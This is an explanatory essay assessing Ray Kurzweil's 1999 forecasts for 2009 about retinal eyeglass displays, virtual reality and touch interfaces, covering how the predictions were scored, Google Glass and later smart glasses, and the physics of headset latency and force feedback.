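# Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 on eyeglass displays, virtual reality and touch interfaces

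## What Kurzweil wrote in 1999 and how his predictions were scored

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author. He built the first optical scanner that could read text in any typeface, used it in a reading machine for blind people, and later developed commercial speech recognition. He has also published technology forecasts since 1990. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote the chapter on 2009 in the present tense and included details such as what people carry, how they write and what a phone call looks like.

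Three groups of predictions in that chapter concern how people see, touch and read through machines. Kurzweil expected computer displays built into eyeglasses, with a tiny laser drawing the image on the wearer's retina. He expected games and meetings to move into virtual environments, and new devices to let people feel objects and other people at a distance. He also expected blind people to carry palm-sized machines that read print aloud, along with navigation devices. In each case somebody had a working device by 2009, but most of the dispute over Kurzweil's record is about whether the number of people using it should count.

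### The law behind the dates

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and predictably. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a long review of his own record, Kurzweil (2010) explains that engineers use the newest technology to make the next one, so each gain speeds up the following gain. Any single method eventually reaches its limits. By the 1950s engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller or cheaper, but that created pressure to find a replacement, and transistors and then integrated circuits continued the overall exponential growth. He traces this growth in computing back to the 1890 US census.

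If a capacity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Kurzweil estimated that the amount of information a given slice of radio spectrum can carry doubles every two and a half years, so over ten years it would grow by a factor of 2^4, or sixteen. He estimated that the number of internet nodes doubles every year, so over the same period it would grow by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. A forecaster who trusts such curves can use them to estimate what a pocket-sized computer will be able to do in ten years, then write a scene based on that estimate.

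But Kurzweil himself limits the law to measures of information. He writes that we still can't predict which project, company or technical standard will win in the marketplace. Display glasses need optics, a battery, a tolerable price and an owner willing to wear them in public, and we can't use doubling curves for memory and processing to predict when any of those will be ready. The 2009 chapter is largely about products and habits, so it goes well beyond what the law could support, even if the law is right.

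Kurzweil writes that, about thirty years before the review, he realised that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and seldom because the inventor cannot get them to work. Some reach the market before the things they depend on are in place, and others after the opportunity has gone. He began collecting data so that he could design each project for the world that would exist when he finished it. Forecasts used this way need accurate dates, because an inventor who launches a sound product five years early can go bankrupt.

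### Two ways to read a prediction

The existence reading scores a prediction as true if at least some people use the technology by the date, while the common-use reading requires the technology to be in ordinary use by then. If only a few army units and some hobbyists wore retinal displays in 2009, the prediction would be true under the first reading but false under the second. Kurzweil relies on the existence reading when he defends the eyeglass prediction, arguing that he never wrote that such displays would be the majority, "or even common".

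The evidence needed to score a prediction sometimes depends on its wording. Kurzweil wrote that haptic technologies, which produce sensations of touch, were "emerging" in 2009. Laboratory demonstrations and a few early products are about the right evidence for that, and mass adoption would almost count against it. In the next sentence he described force-feedback devices, whose motors push back against the user's hand, as "widely used" in games and training simulators. Scoring that claim requires knowing how many players and simulators used them. His claim that games "routinely" include all-encompassing sights and sounds has to be checked against the proportion of games that did, since ten immersive games among thousands would leave it false. He also wrote that virtual environments had "replaced" the chat rooms of the 1990s, so scorers need to check what happened to the chat rooms as well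 as whether virtual environments were in use.

Kurzweil's prediction that the eyeglasses "are used" is hard to score. Taken alone, the phrase would be true even if very few people used them. But it appears in a chapter about ordinary life, near a sentence about what individuals "primarily" use, and a reader in 1999 would probably have pictured something more familiar than specialist military equipment. The literal wording supports Kurzweil, though I think the context favors his critics.

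Kurzweil also interprets words like "routinely" and "commonly" inconsistently. He predicted that telephone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images, and graded this correct while conceding that most US wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. Part of his evidence is the iPhone 4, which Apple introduced in June 2010. Yet he marked down his prediction that deaf people would "commonly" use portable machines that turn speech into text, because the technology existed but was not yet commonly used. He also graded two similar predictions about translation software differently. In the communication chapter of the review, he rated the prediction that people commonly use it on the telephone only "essentially correct". In the disabilities chapter, he rated a prediction that hearing people commonly use translating machines "correct", citing one of the same phone apps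 as evidence.

### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil first published a tally in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. The science journalist John Rennie reported the breakdown of this tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had raised his count to 147 by October.

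| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | no such grade |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions (94 percent) as correct or essentially correct in the January tally, and 127 of 147 (86 percent) in the October one. The book had not changed, so the 39 extra predictions must have come from dividing its sentences more finely or from including predictions he had left out before.

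The scores depend a good deal on how Kurzweil's text is divided into predictions. He wrote in one sentence that games routinely surround the player with sights and sounds, but that a satisfactory tactile environment is not yet available. The October review treats this as two predictions and marks both correct, although the second only forecasts that something will still be missing. The eyeglass passage makes three claims (people use the displays, the wearer still sees the surroundings, a laser puts the image on the retina) but received a single grade, so a product that meets one claim can raise the grade for all three.

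Splitting a prediction can also earn it partial credit. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who later scored the two halves separately marked the first false and the second true. Splitting can also count one failure several times, when three later statements depend on a first one that turns out wrong. Any percentage calculated from these lists therefore depends partly on how someone divided the text.

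### The decade defence

Kurzweil grades a prediction "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a few years of its date. One example is a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second, which he had forecast for 2009 and IBM was building for 2012. He argues that he set his predictions by decade, not by year, and that his critics never accused him of being a few years off, but thought he was off by decades or centuries, or wrong altogether.

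Kurzweil illustrates this with a bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. They staked $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In a film that Kurzweil made about the future, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own picture of the future would still be the better one, because Kapor never claimed that the right year was 2033.

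The argument is strong for a forecast that long. Being four years late is an error of about 13 percent on a thirty-year prediction, but 40 percent on a prediction made in 1999 for 2009. Errors of that kind also ruin the product launches that Kurzweil's method was supposed to time.

Kurzweil's tally relies on the decade defence for only 12 of the 147 predictions. He marked the predictions about eyeglasses, virtual environments, touch devices and reading machines plainly correct without invoking it, so those marks depend mainly on the existence reading. Anyone who prefers the common-use reading does need some version of the decade defence, because they have to decide whether a prediction for 2009 still counts as right if the technology becomes ordinary in 2019 or 2029.

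### Rennie's objection

Rennie granted that some latitude on dates was fair, but he wrote that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His best example is from a 2005 talk, in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones and tablets count as fulfilling this prediction, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because people in the audience had smartphones in their pockets.

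If a prediction was already true in 1999 under the generous existence reading, the fact that it was true in 2009 is no evidence that Kurzweil got the timing right.

Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil objects to "myopic" readings of his words but relies on their exact wording to defend himself. Kurzweil generally responds to critics by saying that they pick out a handful of failures and ignore the rest. This is a reasonable complaint about a list of seven, and the remedy is to have someone, preferably not Kurzweil, score every prediction.

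How well the predictions score depends on who reads them, as an early attempt shows. In December 2008, with a year still to run, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a list of the predictions in *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) and asked where all the "burdensome details" had come from. (Each added detail gives a forecast another way to fail.) One commenter found 9 of 31 items right on a generous interpretation and 2 on a strict one. Another counted 6 of 7 purely technical predictions as right, but only 5 of 24 that also depended on society. This commenter noted that in many of the failures the technology had been available but people had not adopted it.

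### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the most careful outside assessment. He began by scoring ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last. He counted the reading machine for the blind among the successes, with a minor objection about the price. He rated a prediction about the popularity of "virtual experience software" weakly false, but called that verdict contentious.

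He then recruited volunteers to assess the predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), his account of the method, describes how he divided the chapter into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the full list in a different random order. Eighteen people volunteered from the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group on futurology, and nine of them completed assessments. They marked each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. One person assessed all 172 statements and another only ten. Together they made 531 judgements, about three per statement.

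Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011 for his 2009 predictions to come true, but his instructions to the volunteers were strict about language. They had to decide what a word like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and they were not to resolve ambiguities in Kurzweil's favour. Armstrong also told them to think of a prediction as something a person could profit from believing, which is close to Kurzweil's own reason for making forecasts.

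Armstrong (2013) reported in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* that 42 percent of the judgements were true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. Averaging by volunteer, so that the busiest did not dominate, made little difference. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Both groups' shares of true judgements were far below 86 percent. The Youtopia group chose which statements to score and had no instruction to ignore neighbouring predictions, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

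There are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The nine volunteers, from two internet forums, were a small and unusual group, and nobody checked whether they knew the products in question. This is a real concern for specialised equipment. When Armstrong posted his first ten verdicts, one reader leaned towards marking the reading-machine prediction false because he knew of no such device, though Kurzweil's company had been selling one since 2008. The scoring also gave easy predictions as much credit as hard ones. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance, but there is no agreed chance rate for statements like these, and no rival forecaster had scored the same list in 1999.

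Armstrong published the individual judgements as a data file but reported only the totals, so his summary has no separate 2009 scores for displays, virtual reality, touch or aids for the blind. In 2020 he had 34 volunteers judge 105 of the predictions for 2019, and the results were much worse. About half of the 3,078 judgements were "false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. This time he also singled out individual statements. On five of them, all about virtual presence or touch, every volunteer who gave a score chose "false". These included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye, and an all-enveloping tactile environment that is "widely available and fully convincing".

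Kurzweil correctly predicted that full tactile immersion would be missing in 2009, but he expected it by 2019, and it was still missing then.

People discussing the 2019 results suggested two simple explanations for Kurzweil's errors. He may be ten years early on everything, or he may expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case his error grows the further ahead he predicts. Both explanations move the 2009 chapter's predictions to 2019. They give different dates for the 2019 chapter's predictions, which would come true around 2029 under the first explanation and around 2039 under the second.

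### Why forecasters of AI care

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts concern artificial intelligence, and they rest on the same law as his forecast of eyeglass displays. For that reason, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used his chapter on 2009 as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They found the predictions "surprisingly good" but his own assessment of them very inaccurate, which they took as a reason for some doubt about his later forecasts. A forecaster who overrates his own accuracy learns little from his mistakes, so his confidence is a poor guide to how reliable his predicted dates are.

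Still, Kurzweil's bad record on headsets does not necessarily carry over to AI. The Turing test bet depends on whether one machine succeeds under agreed rules, so it is naturally judged by whether the technology exists, not by whether people buy or wear it. Opinions of his software forecasts have also changed over time. In 2008 a commenter on Yudkowsky's post judged Kurzweil's projections of computer hardware pretty good and those of software far too optimistic. By 2020 a commenter on Armstrong's results thought the software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology, because speech recognition and machine translation had recently become good enough for everyday use.

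## Displays in eyeglasses and images projected onto the retina

Engineers had been building head-mounted displays for three decades when Kurzweil wrote his chapter on 2009. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist at Harvard, superimposed simple line drawings on the wearer's view of the room, using a display so heavy that it hung from the ceiling. By the 1990s some pilots had displays in their helmets, and in 1997 MicroOptical, a small Massachusetts company, demonstrated a display inside an eyeglass lens.

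Kurzweil's prediction has four parts that can be checked separately. The display is built into eyeglasses, the wearer still sees the real surroundings, the image seems to hover in front of the wearer, and a tiny laser in the glasses draws that image on the retina. Nearly any augmented reality glasses would satisfy the first three. The laser is the most specific part, and most products since then have lacked it.

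### How a virtual retinal display works

A virtual retinal display draws a picture directly on the retina with lasers, without a screen. Its electronics read the picture one pixel at a time and adjust the brightness of a red, a green and a blue laser to match. (Some early models had only red.) Lenses merge the three beams into one thin beam, which strikes a mirror about a millimetre across. The mirror tilts quickly from side to side and more slowly up and down, so the beam sweeps out the picture line by line. A partly reflective surface in front of the eye then reflects the beam into the pupil while letting light from the room through, and the cornea and lens of the eye focus the beam to a point on the retina.

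The angle at which the beam enters the eye determines where it lands on the retina. A beam at an angle θ to the line of sight lands roughly f × tan θ from the centre of the retina, where f is about 17 millimetres, so a beam at 10 degrees lands about 3 millimetres out. Light from a distant object in that direction would land in the same place, so the wearer sees a spot hovering out in the room. The laser lights only one spot at a time, but it redraws the picture fast enough that the wearer sees a steady image. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels, redrawn 60 times a second, needs 28.8 million spots a second, or about 35 nanoseconds for each.

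Most other display glasses contain a miniature screen that forms the whole picture at once. A lens makes the screen appear large and far away, and a prism or waveguide brings its light to the eye. A waveguide is a thin transparent plate in which light bounces along until tiny gratings or mirrors let it out in front of the pupil. The wearer sees a hovering image in either case. A laser display can be brighter for the same power, and its narrow beam keeps the picture fairly sharp even for people whose eyes focus badly.

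The narrow beam also causes the main difficulty, because it can miss the pupil when the eye turns. If the mirror has width d and sweeps the beam through an angle α, the optics can widen the beam only by narrowing the field of view. For small angles, d × α = w × φ, where w is the width of the beam at the eye and φ is the field of view. A 1-millimetre mirror sweeping through 40 degrees can give a 40-degree picture with a 1-millimetre beam, or a 20-degree picture with a 2-millimetre beam. The pupil sits about 10 millimetres in front of the point around which the eye turns, so a glance 20 degrees to the side moves it more than 3 millimetres, out of the beam, and the picture vanishes. Designers can send copies of the beam to several positions, but this spreads the light more thinly and adds parts.

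Brightness is a problem for all transparent display glasses because they can only add light to the wearer's view. They can't show black, and a dim picture disappears against a sunlit wall. A brighter or wider picture needs more power and so a bigger battery, but ordinary spectacles weigh only about 20 to 40 grams. Faster chips help with some of these problems but don't change the size of the pupil.

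### The devices Kurzweil cited

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil cited devices from four companies to support the prediction. Here is how they compared with his description at the end of 2009.

| Device | Built into eyeglasses | Surroundings visible | Hovering image | Laser onto retina | On sale to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microvision's military display | No, a separate head-worn unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
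| Brother's retinal display | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a prototype |
| NEC's Tele Scouter | Yes, attached to a frame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, planned for late 2010 |
| Vuzix Wrap 920 | Yes | Only around the screens | Yes | No, two small LCD screens | Yes |

The Wrap 920, the only consumer product among them, had no laser. Kurzweil describes it as equivalent to a 67-inch screen seen from ten feet, which is a field of view of about 31 degrees. It played video from an iPod or DVD player through a cable, so it was closer to a private television than to the glasses in his book.

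Kurzweil's account of the Japanese devices is inconsistent. He writes that Brother and NEC "have already been producing" wearable displays that consumers could buy, but two pages later he says NEC was still developing the Tele Scouter, with a commercial release set for late 2010. NEC meant it for businesses, at 7.5 million yen for 30 units, and used Brother's display in it, so the two companies' products are hardly independent examples.

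Microvision's display is the best evidence for Kurzweil's prediction. Several military units had used it for years, including the US Army's Stryker Brigade, whose vehicle commanders could stand in an open hatch and still see the picture from the computer below. This is enough if the prediction only meant that such displays would exist, and if one overlooks that this one wasn't built into eyeglasses. It isn't enough on the reading in the blog Raritania (2012), which took Kurzweil to be describing finished products, as opposed to luxuries or "clunky, cranky, buggy, unmarketable prototypes". Only the Vuzix glasses meet that standard, but they lack the laser.

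Kurzweil replied that he never called such displays common. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, called this and other defences "lawyerly", but the book partly supports Kurzweil's claim. It describes the glasses as "specialized", a word people don't usually use for something everybody owns. The book's timeline also has a twelve-point summary of 2009, which Autodesk co-founder John Walker reproduces in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*. The summary includes reading machines and translating telephones but not eyeglass displays, so Kurzweil probably didn't consider them one of the decade's main changes.

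The modest reading leaves almost nothing to predict. If a few military users are enough to make the prediction true in 2009, most of it was already true when the book came out. In an endnote to the 2009 chapter, Kurzweil reported that Microvision already had a product that projected images onto the retina while the user saw the normal surroundings. He described it as expensive and sold mainly to the military, for pilots. By his account, then, retinal displays were already on the market in 1999, and not only in laboratories, as people sometimes suggest.

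Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting the move into eyeglasses, because Brother's prototype did fit on a spectacle frame. The endnote also contains a more useful forecast from Microvision's chief executive, Richard Rutkowski, who expected a consumer version on a single chip before 2000. Kurzweil repeated this without expressing doubt, and ten years later his best example from Microvision was still a military one.

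### How the claim grew

Kurzweil made a bolder prediction soon after the book. In remarks published in *Accelerating Intelligence* in March 2002, he said that by 2009 devices in "our eyeglasses and contact lenses" would write displays directly onto our retinas (Kurzweil, 2002). The displays would also provide full-immersion virtual reality, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual place and meeting people there. The book had given the same date, but for specialised glasses that added to the wearer's surroundings. In the 2002 prediction, everybody would have the glasses, which could also replace those surroundings.

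He made much the same forecast for 2010 in a 2005 TED talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, and in his book *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year. Kurzweil (2006) gave a later date for retinal images from eyeglasses, "early in the next decade", and predicted that they would be fairly routine by then and that people would no longer need to carry displays.

These later statements matter for scoring the 1999 prediction, although Kurzweil may have meant only a niche product then and grown more ambitious over the next three years. In 2002 he described a 2009 in which everyone had the glasses, and nobody in that audience would have taken him to mean a device used by vehicle commanders in one army brigade.

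Marcott (2010) checked the TED forecast when its year arrived, in *Prediction*, a post for the MIT alumni association. She noted that computers were still everywhere and that her retinas "aren't being written on". She quoted a more generous commenter, who pointed out that Kurzweil had spoken before the iPhone existed and was willing to allow an extra year or two for the technology to reach consumers.

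Kurzweil's own defence was similar. In his 2010 review he conceded that the wording in *The Singularity Is Near* could imply common use, which was "not yet the case". He still graded that version of the prediction "essentially correct", because he thought common use was likely within the next couple of years as computer games moved towards three-dimensional immersion. This forecast of common use, which unusually had a short deadline, failed when the deadline passed in about 2012.

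Kurzweil rated another forecast for 2010, that displays would overlay the real world with guidance and explanations, as correct without qualification. He cited new phone apps that labeled the buildings or people in the camera's view. These apps did part of what he had predicted glasses would do, but people still carried the display instead of wearing it.

### Google Glass

Google announced Glass in April 2012 and began shipping it to selected developers and other early buyers a year later, for $1,500. The glasses had a camera, a touchpad along the temple and a small display above the right eye. They were the first device of their kind that most people had heard of, so they are the natural example for anyone arguing that Kurzweil was right but a few years early.

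Google Glass had a miniature screen of 640 by 360 pixels that shone into a prism, which reflected the picture into the eye. These optics differed from the ones Kurzweil described. Google compared the picture to a 25-inch screen seen from eight feet, which is a field of view of about 15 degrees, half that of the Vuzix glasses. The wearer had to glance up to read it. Recording video could drain the battery in less than an hour.

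Google Glass's camera caused more trouble than its display. Other people couldn't easily tell whether a wearer was filming them, and a Seattle bar banned Glass before the first buyers had received theirs. In 2013 members of the US Congress asked Google how it would protect bystanders, and Google refused to approve face-recognition apps. "Glasshole" became a common insult for wearers. Google opened sales to the general public in the United States in May 2014 and ended them in January 2015. It released a workplace version in 2017 and a cheaper one, at $999, in 2019. Some factories and warehouses used these to let workers read instructions hands-free. Google stopped selling the workplace versions in March 2023.

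By 2013, Glass had shown that a large company could put a transparent display, a camera and a computer on a spectacle frame and sell it for less than many laptops cost. But this is little reason to score Kurzweil's prediction as only four years early. On the existence reading, the prediction doesn't depend on Glass, since soldiers were already using retinal displays. On the common-use reading, Glass doesn't support it, because the consumer version was on open sale in the United States for only about eight months and never became ordinary. If anything, Glass is an example of the badly timed invention that Kurzweil's forecasts were supposed to prevent.

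### Retinal lasers after Glass

A few companies later built what Kurzweil had described. In February 2018 Intel showed Vaunt, a pair of glasses that weighed less than 50 grams and looked ordinary. A low-power laser in the frame bounced a red image off the lens and into the eye. Intel left out a camera, presumably because of Google Glass. It cancelled the project two months later.

The Canadian company North got further with its Focals, which went on sale to the public in late 2018 for $999. A laser projector in the arm sent a beam to a holographic film in the lens, which reflected it towards the pupil. The glasses showed messages, directions and the time. They satisfied all four parts of the prediction, about nine years later than predicted.

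Few people bought North's glasses. The beam had to reach the pupil precisely, so North measured each customer's head in a shop and made the glasses to fit, which made selling them slow. It cut the price to $599 within months. Google bought North in June 2020, and the glasses lost their smart functions at the end of July. In Japan, QD Laser began selling retinal-laser glasses in 2018 for about 600,000 yen. It later concentrated on people with poor eyesight, who benefit most from a picture that doesn't depend on how well the eye focuses.

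Laser displays that project images onto the retina were already on sale when Kurzweil made his prediction, and the technique has since been used in eyeglasses. But makers of later glasses have mostly used tiny screens with waveguides, which allow the eye more room to move.

### Smart glasses in 2025 and 2026

Smart glasses have begun to sell in large numbers, but most have no display. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica launched in 2023, contain cameras, microphones and speakers. The wearer can take photographs, listen to music, or ask an AI model about whatever is in view and hear the answer. Some blind people use them for these spoken descriptions. The glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and their starting price was a fifth of the price of Glass.

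| Glasses | On sale from | Launch price | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass | 2013 | $1,500 | Small screen and prism |
| North Focals | 2018 | $999 | Retinal laser |
| Ray-Ban Meta | 2023 | $299 | None |
| Even Realities G1 | 2024 | $599 | Small screens and waveguides |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | 2025 | $799 | Small screen and waveguide |

EssilorLuxottica had sold about two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses by early 2025. In February 2026 it reported selling more than seven million pairs of smart glasses with Meta during 2025. Nearly all of these must have had only cameras and audio, because the model with a display didn't go on sale in the United States until 30 September that year. This is a substantial market, though phone makers ship more than 150 phones for every such pair. Glasses without a display don't fulfil any part of Kurzweil's prediction in this passage.

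These sales also cast some doubt on the usual explanation that Glass failed because of privacy concerns. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera too and raise the same objections about filming strangers. If millions of people buy them anyway, privacy alone probably didn't cause Glass to fail, and its price and strange appearance must have mattered a good deal.

The Meta Ray-Ban Display is closer to the glasses in the 2009 chapter than anything else a large company has put on general sale. It weighs 69 grams, roughly twice as much as ordinary spectacles, and shows a picture 20 degrees across to the right eye only. The wearer controls it with a wristband that detects signals in the forearm muscles. Meta claims six hours of mixed use on a charge. In January 2026 it postponed the launch in Britain, Canada, France and Italy, saying that American demand had exceeded its limited supply. The shortage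 is a good sign for the product but weak evidence of how many people own one.

For 2019, Kurzweil predicted displays far more advanced than such glasses. In his chapter on that year, people "routinely" use three-dimensional displays in their glasses or contact lenses, which project images onto the retina at a resolution finer than human vision. The displays have three modes. In the first, the image moves with the wearer's head, which suits reading a document. In the second, the image stays in place in the room as the wearer turns, so a distant friend can seem to sit in a particular chair. In the third, the display blocks out the room altogether.

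Glass, Focals and the Meta Ray-Ban Display all work in the simplest of these modes, in which the picture moves with the head. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 could fix images in place in the room. It used scanning lasers, but a waveguide carried their light to the eye. It came out in 2019, the year the chapter's predictions are for, as a $3,500 headset for businesses, and Microsoft stopped making it in 2024. Researchers are still working on the realism that Kurzweil expected by 2019. Gordon Wetzstein, whose Stanford group is developing holographic displays for lightweight spectacles, said they were working on an experience "indistinguishable from the real world" (Stanford, 2025).

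## Virtual reality and the sense of touch

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) defined virtual reality as techniques for creating computer-generated environments "in which human operators can become immersed". Kurzweil expected these environments to be part of games, conversation and medicine by 2009, but he expected touch to lag behind sight and sound. In 2010 he graded all the claims below as correct.

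| Claim for 2009 | Key wording | Kurzweil's main evidence | Does the evidence fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games surround the player with sights and sounds | "routinely" | Wii, Xbox 360, PlayStation 3 | Only if a television counts |
| Virtual environments have replaced chat rooms | "full visual realism" | Second Life, Skype, Cisco video rooms | No single example does |
| Virtual experience software leads digital entertainment after music, images and video | "most popular" | Wii, Kinect, motion simulators | Only if ordinary video games count |
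| Games and training simulators use force feedback | "widely used" | Vibrating controllers, Novint Falcon, flight simulators | Yes for flight training, doubtful for games |
| Doctors train in virtual reality with a haptic interface | "routinely" | Surgical simulators | They existed, but he gives no figure for use |
| Doctors examine patients by touch from a distance | "can" | Video links, remote surgery | No example of touch |
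| A satisfactory, all-encompassing touch environment is missing | "not yet available" | Its absence | Yes |

### Games and meetings on ordinary screens

The three games consoles that Kurzweil cited all show their pictures on a television. A set 93 centimetres wide, seen from 2.5 metres, fills about 21 degrees of the player's view, which spans about 200 degrees in total. Kurzweil defended the grade by noting that he had not predicted "full immersion". He sometimes predicted that for a later date. In the interview *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil (2000) expected full-immersion, shared virtual reality by 2030. But two years later he promised full immersion by 2009, so he can't have distinguished it very clearly from the virtual reality he had already predicted for that year.

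Kurzweil's wording in the book is a bigger problem for this defence. He used "all-encompassing" for both the sights and sounds that games had and the touch environment they lacked. Controllers already vibrated in 2009, but he didn't count that as all-encompassing touch, because people still couldn't hug each other at a distance. By the same standard, a television across the room doesn't give an all-encompassing view.

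For the chat rooms, Kurzweil combined several products that each met part of the prediction. Second Life was a virtual environment, but its characters looked like cartoons. Its 18 million "residents" were registered accounts, and at most about 90,000 people were logged in at once in 2009. Skype showed real faces, but in a video call rather than a virtual place. Cisco had sold about two thousand of its video meeting rooms. Kurzweil also gave about twenty speeches a year through a system called Teleportec, which made him appear to stand behind a podium at the distant venue. He added that no other speaker in the world had one in a personal office, which is good evidence that the technology existed but was rare.

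Chat rooms did decline, and Microsoft closed its free ones in 28 countries in 2003. But most people moved to instant messages and social networks, which consisted of text and photographs. *Claim Chowder*, published by Rad Geek People's Daily on the last day of 2009, argued that many of Kurzweil's predictions had failed because people "found they have better things to do" with their time and money. They had put their effort into blogs, Craigslist, Flickr and MySpace, which were technically very simple.

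Kurzweil ends his chapter with a conversation between himself and Molly, an invented reader speaking from 2009. She has written a brochure for a sensual virtual reality product that "bombed". Molly blames a cluttered market, but the real market in 2009 had hardly any such products.

Whether Kurzweil was right about virtual experience software depends on what counts as such software. He described rafting on virtual rivers, hang-gliding in a virtual Grand Canyon and intimate encounters with film stars, and his later evidence included *Super Mario Galaxy* and a flight simulator. If any game set in a three-dimensional world counts, he was probably right about its popularity, but such games were already popular in 1999. Almost nothing on sale in 2009 counts if the player has to feel surrounded.

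### What a headset has to do

A virtual reality headset holds one or two small screens behind lenses close to the eyes. Sensors measure the position and direction of the head, and a computer draws the scene from that viewpoint for each eye. The headset repeats this 60 to 120 times a second. Unlike the picture in Google Glass, a virtual room must appear to stay still while the wearer moves.

A headset needs a great many pixels to fill the view. Abrash, a programmer who worked on virtual reality at the games company Valve, told game developers in a 2013 talk that a display of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels covering 100 degrees has less than a fiftieth of the pixel density of a phone at normal viewing distance. The headset also needs to locate the head to about a millimetre at a distance of two metres. Abrash knew of no consumer system that came close to that accuracy over a wide enough range of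 movement.

The delay between a head movement and the updated picture, called latency, causes a separate error. The scene is out of place by the speed of the turn multiplied by the delay, so a leisurely turn of 100 degrees a second with a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts it by 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full moon. Abrash wanted a total delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds, at a time when a typical game took 35 or more. The programmer John Carmack, in *Latency mitigation strategies*, judged that 50 milliseconds would feel responsive but "still subtly lagging". He named visible lag as one of the main causes of simulator sickness.

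Designers hide some of the delay by predicting where the head will be and shifting the finished picture at the last moment, but they still haven't eliminated it. Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*, put the delay in commercial headsets at 30 to 60 milliseconds, with Apple's Vision Pro as low as 12. They built a headset that shows live video of the room after only 2 milliseconds and had people try to catch balls from a machine. In the second of two studies, with 30 people, participants preferred delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds to delays of 23 and 29, and caught the most balls at 2.

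Even an image that arrives on time can blur if each pixel stays lit for a whole frame, because the image smears across the retina as the head turns. Abrash calculated that when the head turns at 120 degrees a second, a 60-hertz display smears the image by 2 degrees, or 64 pixels on a display 1,280 pixels and 40 degrees wide. Valve got very realistic results with a scanning laser like the ones Kurzweil had wanted in glasses, because it lights each point only for an instant. Headset makers got a similar effect more cheaply by flashing ordinary screens.

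Consumers could buy a virtual reality headset in 2009. The Vuzix VR920 cost $399, plugged into a computer and, in some games, turned the view as the wearer's head turned. It would have been better evidence than the Wii on the existence reading. But its picture spanned only 32 degrees diagonally, and it couldn't detect the wearer leaning or ducking. Abrash said that parts developed for mobile devices were an important reason virtual reality's prospects had improved by 2013.

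### Force feedback and vibration

A game controller vibrates by spinning a small, off-centre weight. The motor is cheap, uses little power and works without tracking the player's hand. The vibration can signal an explosion or a bump in the road but can't stop the hand from moving through a virtual wall.

A force-feedback device simulates a wall by measuring the hand's position and using motors to push against the hand. The Novint Falcon, released in 2007, did this with three jointed arms connected to a grip. The software usually treats a solid surface as a stiff spring, so if the hand has moved a distance x into the virtual object, the motors push back with a force F = kx, where k is the stiffness.

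Suppose k is 1,000 newtons per metre and the hand moves inward at 0.1 metres a second. At 1,000 updates a second, the hand moves 0.1 millimetres between updates, so the force rises in steps of 0.1 newtons and the wall feels fairly smooth. At 60 updates a second, which is enough for a picture, the hand moves about 1.7 millimetres between updates. The force then jumps by about 1.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a phone, and the wall rattles.

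Slow updates also make the wall return more energy than the hand puts in. The motors hold each force until the next update, so the force is slightly too weak as the hand pushes in and too strong as it moves back out. If the hand pushes to a depth d and moves a distance s between updates, the surplus energy is k × d × s. A real spring of this stiffness stores ½kd², which is 0.05 joules when it is pushed in by one centimetre. The surplus is 2 percent of that at 1,000 updates a second and 33 percent at 60. Unless friction absorbs the surplus, the handle buzzes or kicks.

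Kurzweil correctly noted that the Falcon updated its motors about 1,000 times a second. Laboratory devices had managed the same rate in the mid-1990s, so slow chips weren't the main obstacle to simulating touch. The harder problem is that a device can push a person only if something holds the device in place. The Falcon braced against a desk and pushed with about 9 newtons of force. Supporting an adult who leans on a virtual table could take hundreds of newtons, which would require a heavy frame and motors strong enough to injure the user.

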